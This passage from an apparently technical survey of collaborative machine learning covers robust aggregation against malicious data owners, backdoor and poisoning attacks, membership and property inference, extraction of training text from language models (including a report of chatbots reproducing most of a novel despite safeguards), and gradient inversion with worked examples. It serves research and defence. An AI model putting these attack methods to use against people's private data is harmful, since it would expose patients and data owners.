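All three rules did well in the first example because the honest owners nearly agreed. Suppose instead that the honest owners send 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the attacker sends 1. The honest average is 2, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum's choice are all 1. The fourth honest owner, which might be a hospital that specialises in a rare disease, therefore has no influence on the result.

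A better rule would not solve this. The server receives four 1s and a 5. Because the four 1s have no variance, the definition requires every robust rule to return 1, which would be correct if the 5 had come from an attacker. Here the 5 is honest, so the squared error is 1 and the honest variance is 3. Their ratio is one third, exactly the limit in the table for one bad owner in five.

The attacker didn't even have to misbehave in this example. If all five owners are honest, the average should be 1.8, and a robust rule still returns 1. The owners pay for the protection whether or not anyone attacks them, and the price depends on how many bad owners the server prepares for. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out how much. ("Byzantine" is the usual technical term for participants who may send anything at all.)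 If the server prepares for g bad owners and f are actually bad, the training error that remains in the worst case is proportional to

g / (n − f − g)

With 16 honest owners and no attacker, this is 0.07 if the server is set to tolerate one bad owner and 0.78 if it is set to tolerate seven. The proof uses the same idea as the example above. A minority of honest owners have different data from the rest, the bad owners behave perfectly, and the rule discards the minority's contributions in every round.

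Their experiment shows a similar pattern. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 16 owners. With no attackers and very different data at each owner, accuracy fell from 65.61% under plain averaging to 43.38% under a trimmed mean set to tolerate seven bad owners. When the owners' data were similar, it fell only from 80.24% to 77.87%.

Preparing for too few attackers is worse than preparing for too many. When four attackers sent random numbers and the data differed greatly between owners, a server that prepared for three attackers reached 11.46% accuracy, little better than guessing among ten classes. A server that prepared for four reached 54.58%, and one that prepared for seven reached 43.69%. Since a consortium rarely knows the true number, it will usually have to choose a high one and accept the loss in accuracy. Random numbers are a crude attack,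 so the accuracy lost by overestimating is more informative here than the accuracy under attack.

### Attacks that stay within the normal spread

An attacker can exploit the differences between honest owners without sending anything unusual. Suppose four hospitals, if they trained alone, would set some parameter to 8, 9, 11 and 12, and the best compromise is 10. In each round of joint training, each hospital sends the difference between its preferred value and the current one. The attacker sends what a hospital that prefers 8 would send.

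If the server uses the median, training stops at 9. At that point the honest hospitals send −1, 0, 2 and 3, the attacker sends −1, and the median of the five is 0, even though the honest updates average 1 and would move the model towards 10. The attacker sends the same update as one of the honest hospitals in every round, so a longer record of its behaviour would not expose it. A plain average would have settled at 9.6, which is closer to the right answer, so robust rules can make small errors worse even though they prevent large ones.

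If all four hospitals preferred 10, the same attacker would achieve nothing, because the median would be 10. The spread of the honest updates gives an attacker room to hide a bias. Allouah and colleagues show that this spread limits every training method that withstands f bad owners out of n. In some cases, the model's error relative to the best compromise is at least of the order of (f / n) × ζ², where ζ² again measures how much the honest owners differ. For training with a robust rule, they prove an upper limit on the error of 4κζ², which does not depend on the number of rounds, plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

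*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a similar lower limit with only two honest owners, whose losses push the model in different directions. The proof constructs a combining rule that meets the definition of robustness but makes training minimise a different function from the owners' average loss. Longer training therefore brings the model closer to the minimum of the wrong function.

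Large models also make it easier for an attacker to hide a large change to a single parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates typically differ from their average by about 0.01 in each parameter. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 1,000,000 × 2 × 0.01² = 200. An attacker estimates the average and sends it for every parameter except one, which it shifts by 5. Its squared distance to each honest update is about 100 + 25 = 125. The forged update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, so Krum selects it, even though one parameter is off by 500 times the normal variation.

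The median would stop this attack because it is computed separately for each parameter, but it would not stop an attacker who changes many parameters slightly, keeping each within its normal range. Those small changes may be enough to create a backdoor, since the definition limits how far the result can move but not how the model behaves afterward.

### Mixing updates before combining them

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) points out that most robust rules, including Krum, rely on owners having similar data. To address this, it adopts nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, itself included, where n is the number of owners and f is the number assumed to be malicious. Honest updates become more alike because each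 is now an average of many, and an extreme update enters few of these averages because it is far from the honest updates.

Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

(8f / (n − f)) × (κ + 1)

For the median with one bad owner in 100, mixing lowers the guaranteed coefficient from 4.1 to about 0.4. With four bad owners in 17, however, mixing raises it from 8.3 to 23, so the theory gives no reason to mix in small groups.

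The experiments were more encouraging. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 owners, whose data differed greatly and four of whom were attackers. They tested each rule against five attacks, and the table shows its accuracy under the most damaging one. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
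| Median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |

In the Mimic attack, the attackers just copy an honest owner's update. This reduced the median to 64%, and mixing brought it back to 97%. Flipped labels, which need no forged updates, reduced the trimmed mean to 37%, against 95% with mixing.

The figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods would do in practice, because each is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and a server without clean test data couldn't identify that point. A worst-case loss of about 20 percentage points is also large for such an easy task. Mixing doesn't help the lone owner who sent 5 either, because the combined procedure is itself a robust rule and must return 1.

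It is hard to say which defence is best overall. Raj and colleagues complain that results are difficult to compare because studies use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures of success.

Another approach tests how updates affect the model's predictions, rather than measuring distances. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019), the server averages small batches of updates into trial models and sends each model to several other owners, who test it on their own data and report whether it gets each class right. Batches with many bad reports get less weight. Because each report is only yes or no, a dishonest tester can't outweigh the others by submitting an extreme score. An unusual but useful update can pass the test if several owners hold data of each class. But the test only finds mistakes on data that some tester has, and Zhao and colleagues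 excluded backdoors that depend on an artificial trigger.

All these methods need access to individual updates or to models built from a few of them, which conflicts with secure aggregation. Random noise that owners add for privacy makes robust combination harder still. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) derives an error term that mixes the effects of the noise and the robust rule. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) traces the difficulty of both robustness and owner-level privacy to differences between the owners' data.

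### Why it helps to know who sent which record

If the owners pool their records instead of exchanging updates, whoever trains the model should track the source of each record. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows how much difference this makes.

If an attacker can corrupt a fraction α of the records in one large dataset, spread over it in any way, no training method can guarantee an error rate below α / (1 − α), according to a 1993 theorem. For α = 20% that limit is 25%, and collecting more data doesn't lower it. But if the corrupt 20% all come from one of five hospitals, and each record is marked with the hospital it came from, there is a method whose error approaches the best possible as each hospital supplies more records. This method works as long as fewer than half the sources are bad.

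For each pair of datasets, the method looks for the model whose error rates on the two differ most. If even that difference is small, training on one dataset is about as good as training on the other. A source counts as trusted if its dataset is close in this sense to those of at least half of the other sources, and the final model trains on all the trusted data.

A bad source can pass this filter only if it is close to at least one honest source, because there are too few bad sources to make up half of the others. A source that close can't do much damage. As the datasets grow, chance differences between honest sources shrink, so the filter can require a closer match, and an attacker has to supply data nearly as good as honest data to pass.

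The source labels are essential to this result. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if the trainer merges all the records and discards these labels, one bad hospital in five can cause an error rate above 3% with a probability of more than one in 20. This holds however many records there are, even in a case where a perfect model exists.

Adding more data owners does not make up for having too few records from each one. If each hospital has only ten patients, honest datasets differ a lot by chance, so a fixed share of bad ones can go undetected no matter how many hospitals join. This is a problem for networks of phones, where each owner may have very little data.

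The paper also asks whether an honest owner gains from joining when some of the others may be malicious. With k honest sources of m records each, the extra error is roughly of the order of

1 / √(k × m) + α / √m

compared with 1 / √m for a hospital that trains alone. For four honest hospitals and one bad one with 10,000 records each, this gives 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007, against 0.01 alone. However, the formula leaves out constants, which are larger for the second term. With the paper's own constants, and a model whose complexity term shrinks at the usual rate, the guarantee for one bad hospital in five is slightly worse than for a hospital on its own. For one in twenty it is less than half as large, so the case for joining is much stronger there.

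All of this assumes that honest sources draw their records from the same population. The filter would reject the rare-disease hospital, just as the median excluded it. Konstantinov and colleagues attribute their more hopeful conclusion to this assumption, since the work on attackers who choose among genuine records allows the sources to differ. They also don't account for computing time, and searching all possible models for the one that best separates two datasets would be impractical for a neural network.

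### Letting separately trained models vote

Voting also uses the boundary between one owner's data and another's, and it is much easier to carry out. An owner's bad records can affect only its own model and that model's one vote. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) compared voting with ordinary joint training under MPC, in which a few servers train one model on secret-shared records.

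The first attack was on the ordinary method. Twenty owners, one of them malicious, jointly trained a simple model to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The malicious owner added 100 images of ones with a white pixel in the top left corner, all labelled as sevens. The finished model classified all 100 target images with the white pixel as sevens, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at about 99%.

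The malicious owner also tried to make the model misclassify 100 specific test images without any trigger, by supplying those images with false labels. This worked for 94% to 98% of the images, depending on how the owner chose them, and for 83% to 90% in a version with all ten digits. These attacks were easier to detect than the backdoor. They lowered the model's accuracy on ones and sevens by 5 to 10 percentage points, which a careful consortium would notice.

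SafeNet, the proposed defence, works as follows:

1. Each owner sets aside a tenth of its records for testing and trains a model on the rest.
2. It sends secret shares of the model and the test records to the servers.
3. Under MPC, the servers pool the test records, measure each model's accuracy on them and exclude any model below an agreed threshold.
4. For each new case, the remaining models vote, and the servers return the most common answer.

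The accuracy filter removes only very poor models. In a worked example with ten owners, Chaudhari and colleagues set the threshold at 30%. A model with a backdoor passes easily if its owner also trained it on normal records, so the protection comes mainly from the vote.

The simplest guarantee applies to a single answer. If 15 of 20 models vote for one class and five for another, an attacker has to change at least five votes to produce a tie. So if at most four owners are bad, the answer is the same as if every owner were honest. This holds even if the bad owners submit forged models instead of models trained on poisoned data. However, the guarantee requires that bad owners can't use their own test records to get honest models excluded. Chaudhari and colleagues ensure this with a condition on the threshold and the number of test records.

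A second theorem concerns new cases in general. If m owners take part and each honest model is wrong with probability at most p, the vote is right "with high probability" as long as the number of bad owners is below

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

For 20 owners and p = 10%, that allows eight bad ones, but the probability of a correct answer is low near that limit. The paper's formula guarantees a probability of about 98% with two bad owners but only 18% with eight. These are lower bounds, and an exact calculation for eight bad owners gives about 66%, which is still far below the 90% accuracy of a single honest model.

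Both figures also assume that honest models make mistakes independently. Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult cases, and an attacker can target those cases.

In the experiments, SafeNet did better than the theorem guarantees. On images of ones and sevens, the backdoor success rate was 0% with up to nine of the 20 owners poisoned. Chaudhari and colleagues then let the attacker choose a different set of nine owners for each test image, which no real attacker could do, and the vote resisted the attack about as well as before. With all ten digits, this stronger attacker succeeded on no more than half of its targets.

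Images the models were already unsure about were easier to attack. In the test with ones and sevens, with one owner's data poisoned, the attacker got the wrong answer it wanted on 21% of these images, although the models would have gotten some of those wrong anyway.

Voting reduced accuracy only slightly in most of these tests. On all ten digits, SafeNet reached 88.7%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary joint training, and on pictures of clothing it was slightly more accurate. A single owner's model reached only about 80% on the digits, so owners still gained from cooperating.

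The defence becomes much weaker when each owner's model is poor, as happens when owners have few records or the task is hard. Many votes are then already wrong, so an attacker needs to add only a few more to change the result. On CIFAR-10 with ten owners, single models were right 54% of the time and the vote was right 62.8% of the time. SafeNet could guarantee an accuracy of only 51.9% against one poisoned owner and 39.8% against two.

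SafeNet's protection can also break down when the owners' data differ greatly. Chaudhari and colleagues divided the clothing pictures so unevenly that most owners had only a few kinds of garment. The models then averaged 17% accuracy on the pooled test records, and the protection failed. They advise owners not to use SafeNet in such cases. The servers can detect the problem early because they measure every model's accuracy before anyone relies on the vote.

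One possible remedy is to train each voting model on several owners' data. Each model then has more data to learn from, but a bad owner spoils every model it helps to train. Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with an earlier method of this kind, using groups of two or four drawn from 100 owners. SafeNet kept a higher guaranteed accuracy when many owners were poisoned.

Some joint projects can't use a vote. The drug companies' model predicts positions in three dimensions, and five such predictions have no majority. A vote would also do little to detect money laundering, because each bank's model would learn from only one end of every transfer.

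## What the finished model reveals about each owner's records

In the flu example, Helen hid everything about the seventh organisation's patients except what the final model reveals, which can be a lot. The owners want a model that depends on their records, so anyone who can query it can look for traces of those records in its outputs.

### Four kinds of leakage

An attacker may want any of four things:

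- Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If all the records came from a cancer trial, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.
- Attribute inference means working out a missing field in a record that the attacker partly knows, such as the income of a customer whose age and occupation it has.
- Property inference means learning a statistic of an owner's whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a disease.
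- Extraction means recovering text or images from the training data, such as a sentence from a patient's file.

Property inference mainly threatens the owner, not the people in its records. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of a company that trains a spam filter on its internal emails. The filter could reveal that the mood of those emails turns negative near the end of a financial quarter, which might mean the company is doing badly.

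The other three kinds fit a single game, which Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, describe as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set and picks one more item at random from a set of candidates that the attacker knows.
2. The challenger trains a model on the training set and the chosen item.
3. The attacker puts questions to the model.
4. The attacker names a candidate and wins if it is the chosen one.

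The set of candidates determines the kind of attack. In membership inference it contains one record and the option of no record at all. In attribute inference it contains versions of one person's record that differ only in the unknown field. For a stolen credit card number, it contains every possible number. (In another version of the game, the attacker may also add records before training.)

With many candidates, the attacker can rank them from most to least likely. Tramèr and colleagues measure the leak in bits, as log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the right one). In one test they report, an existing attack needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find a six-digit secret hidden in a language model's training text, compared with about 500,000 for blind guessing. The leak was therefore 19.9 − 13.1 = 6.8 bits, even though the model never had to print the secret.

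### Why average accuracy misleads

For years, researchers judged membership inference by how often the attacker guessed right on an even mix of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) show the flaw in this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks on 100,000 people. The first is always right about a known group of 100 and guesses at random for everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both average 50,050 correct guesses, so they score the same, although only the first exposes anyone's membership.

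Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the simplest membership attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if its loss is low. On a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, this attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, its most confident guesses, only 48% were members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which attackers rarely want to do. It was poor at recognising members because many photographs are easy for any model to classify, so their loss is low whether or not the model trained on them.

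Carlini and colleagues measure an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it correctly identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members). Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high. Suppose 2,000 of a city's million residents are in the training data, and an attack identifies 10% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 200 members and 9,980 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would still flag 998 non-members.

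Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Like accuracy, the AUC can be low even when the attack can tell with certainty whether a few particular people are members.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The attack that Carlini and colleagues propose corrects for how easy each record is. It compares the model with others that the attacker trains itself:

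1. The attacker collects data similar to the training data and draws many random training sets from it.
2. For each set, it trains one comparison model with the target record and one without.
3. It asks every comparison model about the record, notes the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer, and converts it into the score log(p / (1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, while p and the loss do not.
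4. It fits one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the record and another to the scores of those trained without it.
5. It asks the real model about the record and divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

A high ratio is evidence that the record was in the training data. Suppose a jointly trained model diagnoses diabetes, and the target is a patient with unusual symptoms. Comparison models without her record give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 88%, which is a score of 2. Models with her record give it 98.2%, a score of 4. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The real model gives 98.0%, a score of 3.9, so the ratio is

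e^(−(3.9 − 4)² / 2) / e^(−(3.9 − 2)² / 2) = e^1.8 ≈ 6

For a patient with typical symptoms, the comparison models might average 4.0 without the record and 4.2 with it. The same answer of 98.0% then gives a ratio of 0.96, which is very weak evidence either way. The simple loss attack would treat the two patients alike.

Even a ratio of 6 is too weak for the attacker to conclude with confidence that the unusual patient's record was in the training data, because about 3% of models trained without it would score 3.9 or higher. To reduce that share to 0.1%, the attacker would have to require a score of about 5.1, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%.

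On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio test identified 8.4% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss attack identified none. The improvement was small by the older measure, average accuracy, which rose from 59.4% to 63.8%. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, the test identified 27.6% of the training records.

These results required 256 comparison models, which was practical for small image models that each trained in about six minutes. A version of the attack that needs less computation uses only models trained without the target record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing a target. It finds at most a fifth fewer members at the same false-positive rate.

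### What one owner can pin on the others

A dishonest owner is well placed to run such a test. It has records of the right kind, usually knows how the group trained the model, and knows part of the training data exactly. It can train every comparison model on its own records too, so that only the other owners' data remain uncertain.

A data owner can also subtract its own contribution from what it learns about the joint data. Suppose two hospitals contribute 2,000 patients each, and 33% of the first hospital's patients are women. If the first hospital infers that women make up 50% of the joint data, it can calculate that they make up 67% of the second hospital's patients. With five hospitals of equal size, the first could calculate only that the other four average about 54%. All four might be close to that figure, or one might have 97% and the rest 40%.

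Suppose one owner uses a membership test and finds that a patient was in the training data, but she isn't in that owner's files. If there are only two owners, she must be in the other's files. With five owners there are four possibilities, although her home town may narrow them down. If all the owners but one collude and none of them has her record, it must have come from the remaining owner.

A model's answers may also contain hints about which owner supplied a record. Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence against false patterns is meant to remove these hints. An attacker could train a second model to find them, but would need enough records whose owners the attacker already knew.

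*Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) tests how much one owner can learn about another's dataset when the cryptography works perfectly. Two owners train a model together without seeing each other's records, and afterwards both can only ask the model for predictions. The attacking owner is honest-but-curious and contributes genuine data. It knows that the other owner's records split either 33:67 or 67:33 between two values of a sensitive field, such as men and women, and tries to find out which.

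The attacker takes extra data from the same population and builds 100 imitation datasets for the other owner, half with each split. It adds its own records to each dataset and trains a model on it. It then sends the same queries, up to 1,000 of them, to all 100 models and trains a simple classifier to infer the split from a model's full list of outputs. Finally, it applies the classifier to the real joint model's outputs. One output would reveal almost nothing about a whole dataset, but small shifts across hundreds of outputs can together reveal the split.

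The table shows how often this gave the right split. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What the model predicts | What the attacker wants to know | Sensitive field used in training | Field removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, from census records | Income | 98% | 96% |
| Education, from census records | Gender | 83% | 81% |
| Hospital stay, from patient records | Number of medical claims | 75% | 71% |
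| Hospital stay, from patient records | Gender | 61% | 59% |
| Crime rate, from community statistics | Income | 78% | 60% |
| Whether a doctor's review is positive | The doctors' main specialty | – | 74% |

Removing the sensitive field often helped little, because other fields contain much of the same information. For example, occupation and working hours help predict income.

The test made the attacker's task fairly easy in two ways. First, the attacker had to choose between only two very different splits. When it had to choose among five possible shares of one gender, from 10% to 90%, it was right 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Second, for the census and patient records, the attacker had 10,000 extra records, five times what either owner contributed to the model. A company with that much suitable data of its own would have less reason to join, and the attack was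 less accurate with 4,000 extra records.

An owner who joins an existing group is especially exposed, because the others can compare the models from before and after it joined. In a test where a third party joined, the attacker correctly identified the more common gender in the newcomer's data 63% to 87% of the time. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to weaken with more than two parties, because it becomes harder to tell whose data has the property. Admitting several new members at once would make them harder to tell apart.

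### Leakage or learning?

Some of what a model reveals about people is what its owners wanted to learn. Suppose several hospitals train a model and correctly learn from it that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer reads the result and raises the premium of a smoker who has never been to any of these hospitals. The model has cost her money, but it can't have leaked her record, because the hospitals never had one.

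If an insurer would have reached the same conclusion about a smoker without her record, the model revealed a fact about smokers in general, and she would have paid more whether or not she took part. The likelihood-ratio test also compares results with and without a given record, and differential privacy sets a formal limit on how much those results can differ. Neither protects her from the higher premium, which only rules about how insurers may use such findings could prevent.

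The accuracy of attribute inference can overstate how much a model leaks about the people in its training data. Suppose an attacker uses a model to guess who smokes and is right about 80% of the patients in the training data. If the attacker is also right about 78% of similar people who were never in the data, only two percentage points come from the patients' participation.

Whether property inference counts as a privacy leak depends on whether the secret belongs to a patient or to the hospital. Removing one patient hardly changes a hospital's share of women, so the share reveals almost nothing about that patient. But if the whole hospital is removed, its figures leave the model entirely, so the model leaks information about the hospital even if it leaks nothing about any one patient. Chase and colleagues note that the usual form of differential privacy, which protects single records, does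 not prevent this leak.

This kind of leak may also be impossible to stop without making the model worse. Zhang and colleagues added an artificial field to some of their datasets and controlled what it was related to. When the field was related to what the model had to predict, the attack was right at least 74% of the time. When it was related only to some of the other fields, the attack on models trained with all the fields usually did little better than guessing. So the attack depended mostly on relationships the model was supposed to learn.

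### Membership in large language models

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured leakage and learning separately in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated one stage of training for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published both the training data and the order in which the model received them. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they inserted one, chosen at random, into the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had otherwise received the same data.

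On scientific papers it had not been trained on, the new model gave the correct word or word piece an average probability about 4.3% higher than the original model did, because training on other papers had improved its predictions for papers in general. Training on a paper once added only about another 2.3%. Anyone who compared the two models without a control group could therefore conclude that the new one had been trained on papers that were not in its training data.

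Single documents were hard to identify even with the original model for comparison, which no real attacker would have. The likelihood comparison reached an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. Short posts from a question-and-answer site were easier to identify, and an attacker with similar posts for calibration could find 52% of them.

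Collections were much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the inserted documents. In joint training, each owner contributes a collection, so someone who holds a few dozen of a company's documents might be able to show that the company took part without being able to say which documents it used. The test requires comparable documents that were definitely not in the training data, and it needs 87 pairs if the only model available for comparison is the one published before this stage of training.

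Repetition also makes a document easier to detect. The test detected 6% of papers that the model was trained on once, 41% of those it was trained on four times and 79% of those it was trained on eight times, although the last two figures are based on only about 100 pairs each. Joint training can cause this repetition by accident. Two hospitals may have treated the same patient, and if they can't see each other's records, they can't easily remove the duplicate records.

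Other studies also find that membership inference is weak against language models that see most of their data once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models to run the likelihood-ratio test on models with up to a billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary conditions but rose to 0.797 in one model after ten passes over the data.

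*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 membership inference attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Some of that score may reflect how predictable the text was rather than membership, because the study matched members and non-members by quality, date and vocabulary where it could, but not by predictability. When Banaei and colleagues also matched documents by predictability, attacks without a comparison model scored at most 0.566.

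These results are less reassuring for a group that trains an existing model further on a small private dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares the further-trained model with the original, so the attacker doesn't need to train anything. The attack looks at the places in a text where the further-trained model's best guess for the next word is wrong. If the further training raised the probability of the correct word in most of these places, the text was probably in the private dataset.

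At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method identified 66.3% of the training records for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after three training passes over encyclopedia text. For Llama 2, which has seven billion parameters, it identified 46.7% on news articles.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the model was further trained. It found 82.6% of members when the researchers adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters on another set of news articles, and 1.5% when they trained only a small set of added parameters, a common technique called LoRA. For Llama 2 the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. A consortium could therefore reduce this risk considerably by training fewer parameters, though LoRA doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

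### Extracting text and images

An attacker can extract training records from a model without a list of suspected ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), and each passage appeared in only one training document. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a 2023 attack that recovered training images from diffusion models, which generate pictures.

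Larger models can reproduce nearly whole books. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 the first 500 tokens (words or word pieces) of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and reconstructed almost all of the text. Popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also found that the amount of text that could be extracted varied widely between books and between models.

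Commercial chatbots have safeguards against such copying, but these don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 two chatbots reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel when simply asked to. Most of the paper's experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

How easily a model reproduces a famous novel is a poor guide to the risk for a patient's file, which may appear in the training data only once. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that looked most like training data were in the training set, but none was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore succeed on a record that the model will almost never reproduce.

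Tests that count only exact copies can also miss leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage for which the measured probability was zero for an exact copy but 86% for a copy with a few small differences. A copy of a medical record with one comma changed would expose the patient just as much as an exact copy.

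*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) simulates seven data owners with separate collections, such as news, program code and mathematics. Each owner starts from the same public model, trains an additional module on its own texts and shares only that module. The combined model chooses which modules to use for each piece of text. A user can switch off any owner's module, which removes that owner's data from the model's answers.

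The researchers took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and used it to generate ten continuations for each document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that had seen none of the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Model trained further on the mathematics data alone | 1.6% |
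| Combined model with the mathematics module | 0.7% |

The public model's 0.1% reflects texts so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them, so it is not leakage. The other 0.6 percentage points in the combined model come from training on the collection. Shi and colleagues regard these rates as a likely upper limit for their seven collections, because the mathematics collection was the smallest and its module made three passes over the data. But this limit applies only to the attack they used, and a stronger one might recover more.

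The modular design also makes it easier to tell whose data leaked. If the model reproduces a passage only when the mathematics module is on, the passage almost certainly came from that module's owner. Since users can choose which modules to run, someone who has the parameters may be able to get a figure closer to the 1.6% than the combined model's.

The researchers consider 0.6% tolerable for owners who can accept a small leak, and advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy. At the same rate, if a hospital contributed 10,000 patient files, someone could extract about 60 of them because the model had trained on them.

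## What the updates exchanged during training reveal

Updates shared in federated learning can expose private records because each owner calculates its updates from its records. This weakens the usual argument for federated learning, that records stay private because they never leave their owner. A finished model combines thousands of training steps on everyone's data, but a single update may reflect only a few dozen records from one owner. Reconstructing those records from the update is called gradient inversion.

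### Division is enough in the simplest case

Consider one neuron in the first layer of a network. It multiplies each field of a record by a weight and adds a number called the bias. With two fields, the result is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

To improve the model, the owner's software calculates how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. These rates make up the gradient. Let δ, usually called the error, be the rate at which the loss changes with z. Raising w₁ slightly raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is δ × x₁, and the gradient for w₂ is δ × x₂. Raising the bias raises z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is δ. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore gives the inputs x₁ and x₂.

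Suppose a patient has had two hospital stays and three prescriptions, and the error is 0.5. The weight gradient is 0.5 × (2, 3) = (1.0, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Anyone who sees both gradients can recover the patient's data by calculating (1.0, 1.5) / 0.5 = (2, 3). After a single training step, the update is the gradient multiplied by a fixed step size, which cancels out in the division.

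Owners usually train on many records at once, and adding up the gradients hides the individual records. If a second patient has four hospital stays, one prescription and an error of −0.25, that record contributes (−1.0, −0.25) to the weight gradient and −0.25 to the bias gradient. The sums for the two patients are (0, 1.25) and 0.25, and division now gives (0, 5), a patient with no hospital stays and five prescriptions who appears in no owner's data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such mistakes are hard to spot in tables. An attacker can often see that a reconstructed photograph is wrong, but a false row of numbers may look as plausible as a real one.

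Summing gradients does not hide a record if some neuron responds to that record alone. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever z is negative, and a record that gets a zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If another neuron responds only to the first patient, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that patient's record, (2, 3). The attacker can then run this record through its own copy of the model to calculate its contribution to the first neuron's gradients, (1.0, 1.5) and 0.5. Subtracting these from the sums leaves (−1.0, −0.25) and −0.25, and dividing again gives the second patient's record, (4, 1).

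*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) turns this into an attack on large batches. To calculate a record's contribution, the attacker needs its label, such as the diagnosis. The attacker tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no label does, the candidate is a mixture like (0, 5) and the attacker discards it. Subtracting a recovered record's contribution can leave another neuron with only one unknown record, so the attacker repeats the process until no such neuron remains.

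The table shows the share of records that an honest-but-curious server recovered exactly from one update, depending on how many records the owner trained on.

| Data | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Motion data from phones | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

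The conditions favoured the attacker. The network had only two layers and random starting parameters, and the owner took a single training step. The attack also requires a first layer that connects every input to every neuron, while networks for photographs usually begin with filters that each look at a small patch.

The attack found unusual records first, because they activated neurons that respond to little else. In one batch of 256 pictures, it recovered 61, mostly ones unlike the rest, and then could recover no more. The record of a patient with a rare disease may therefore be more likely than average to be recovered.

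### Searching for records that fit the update

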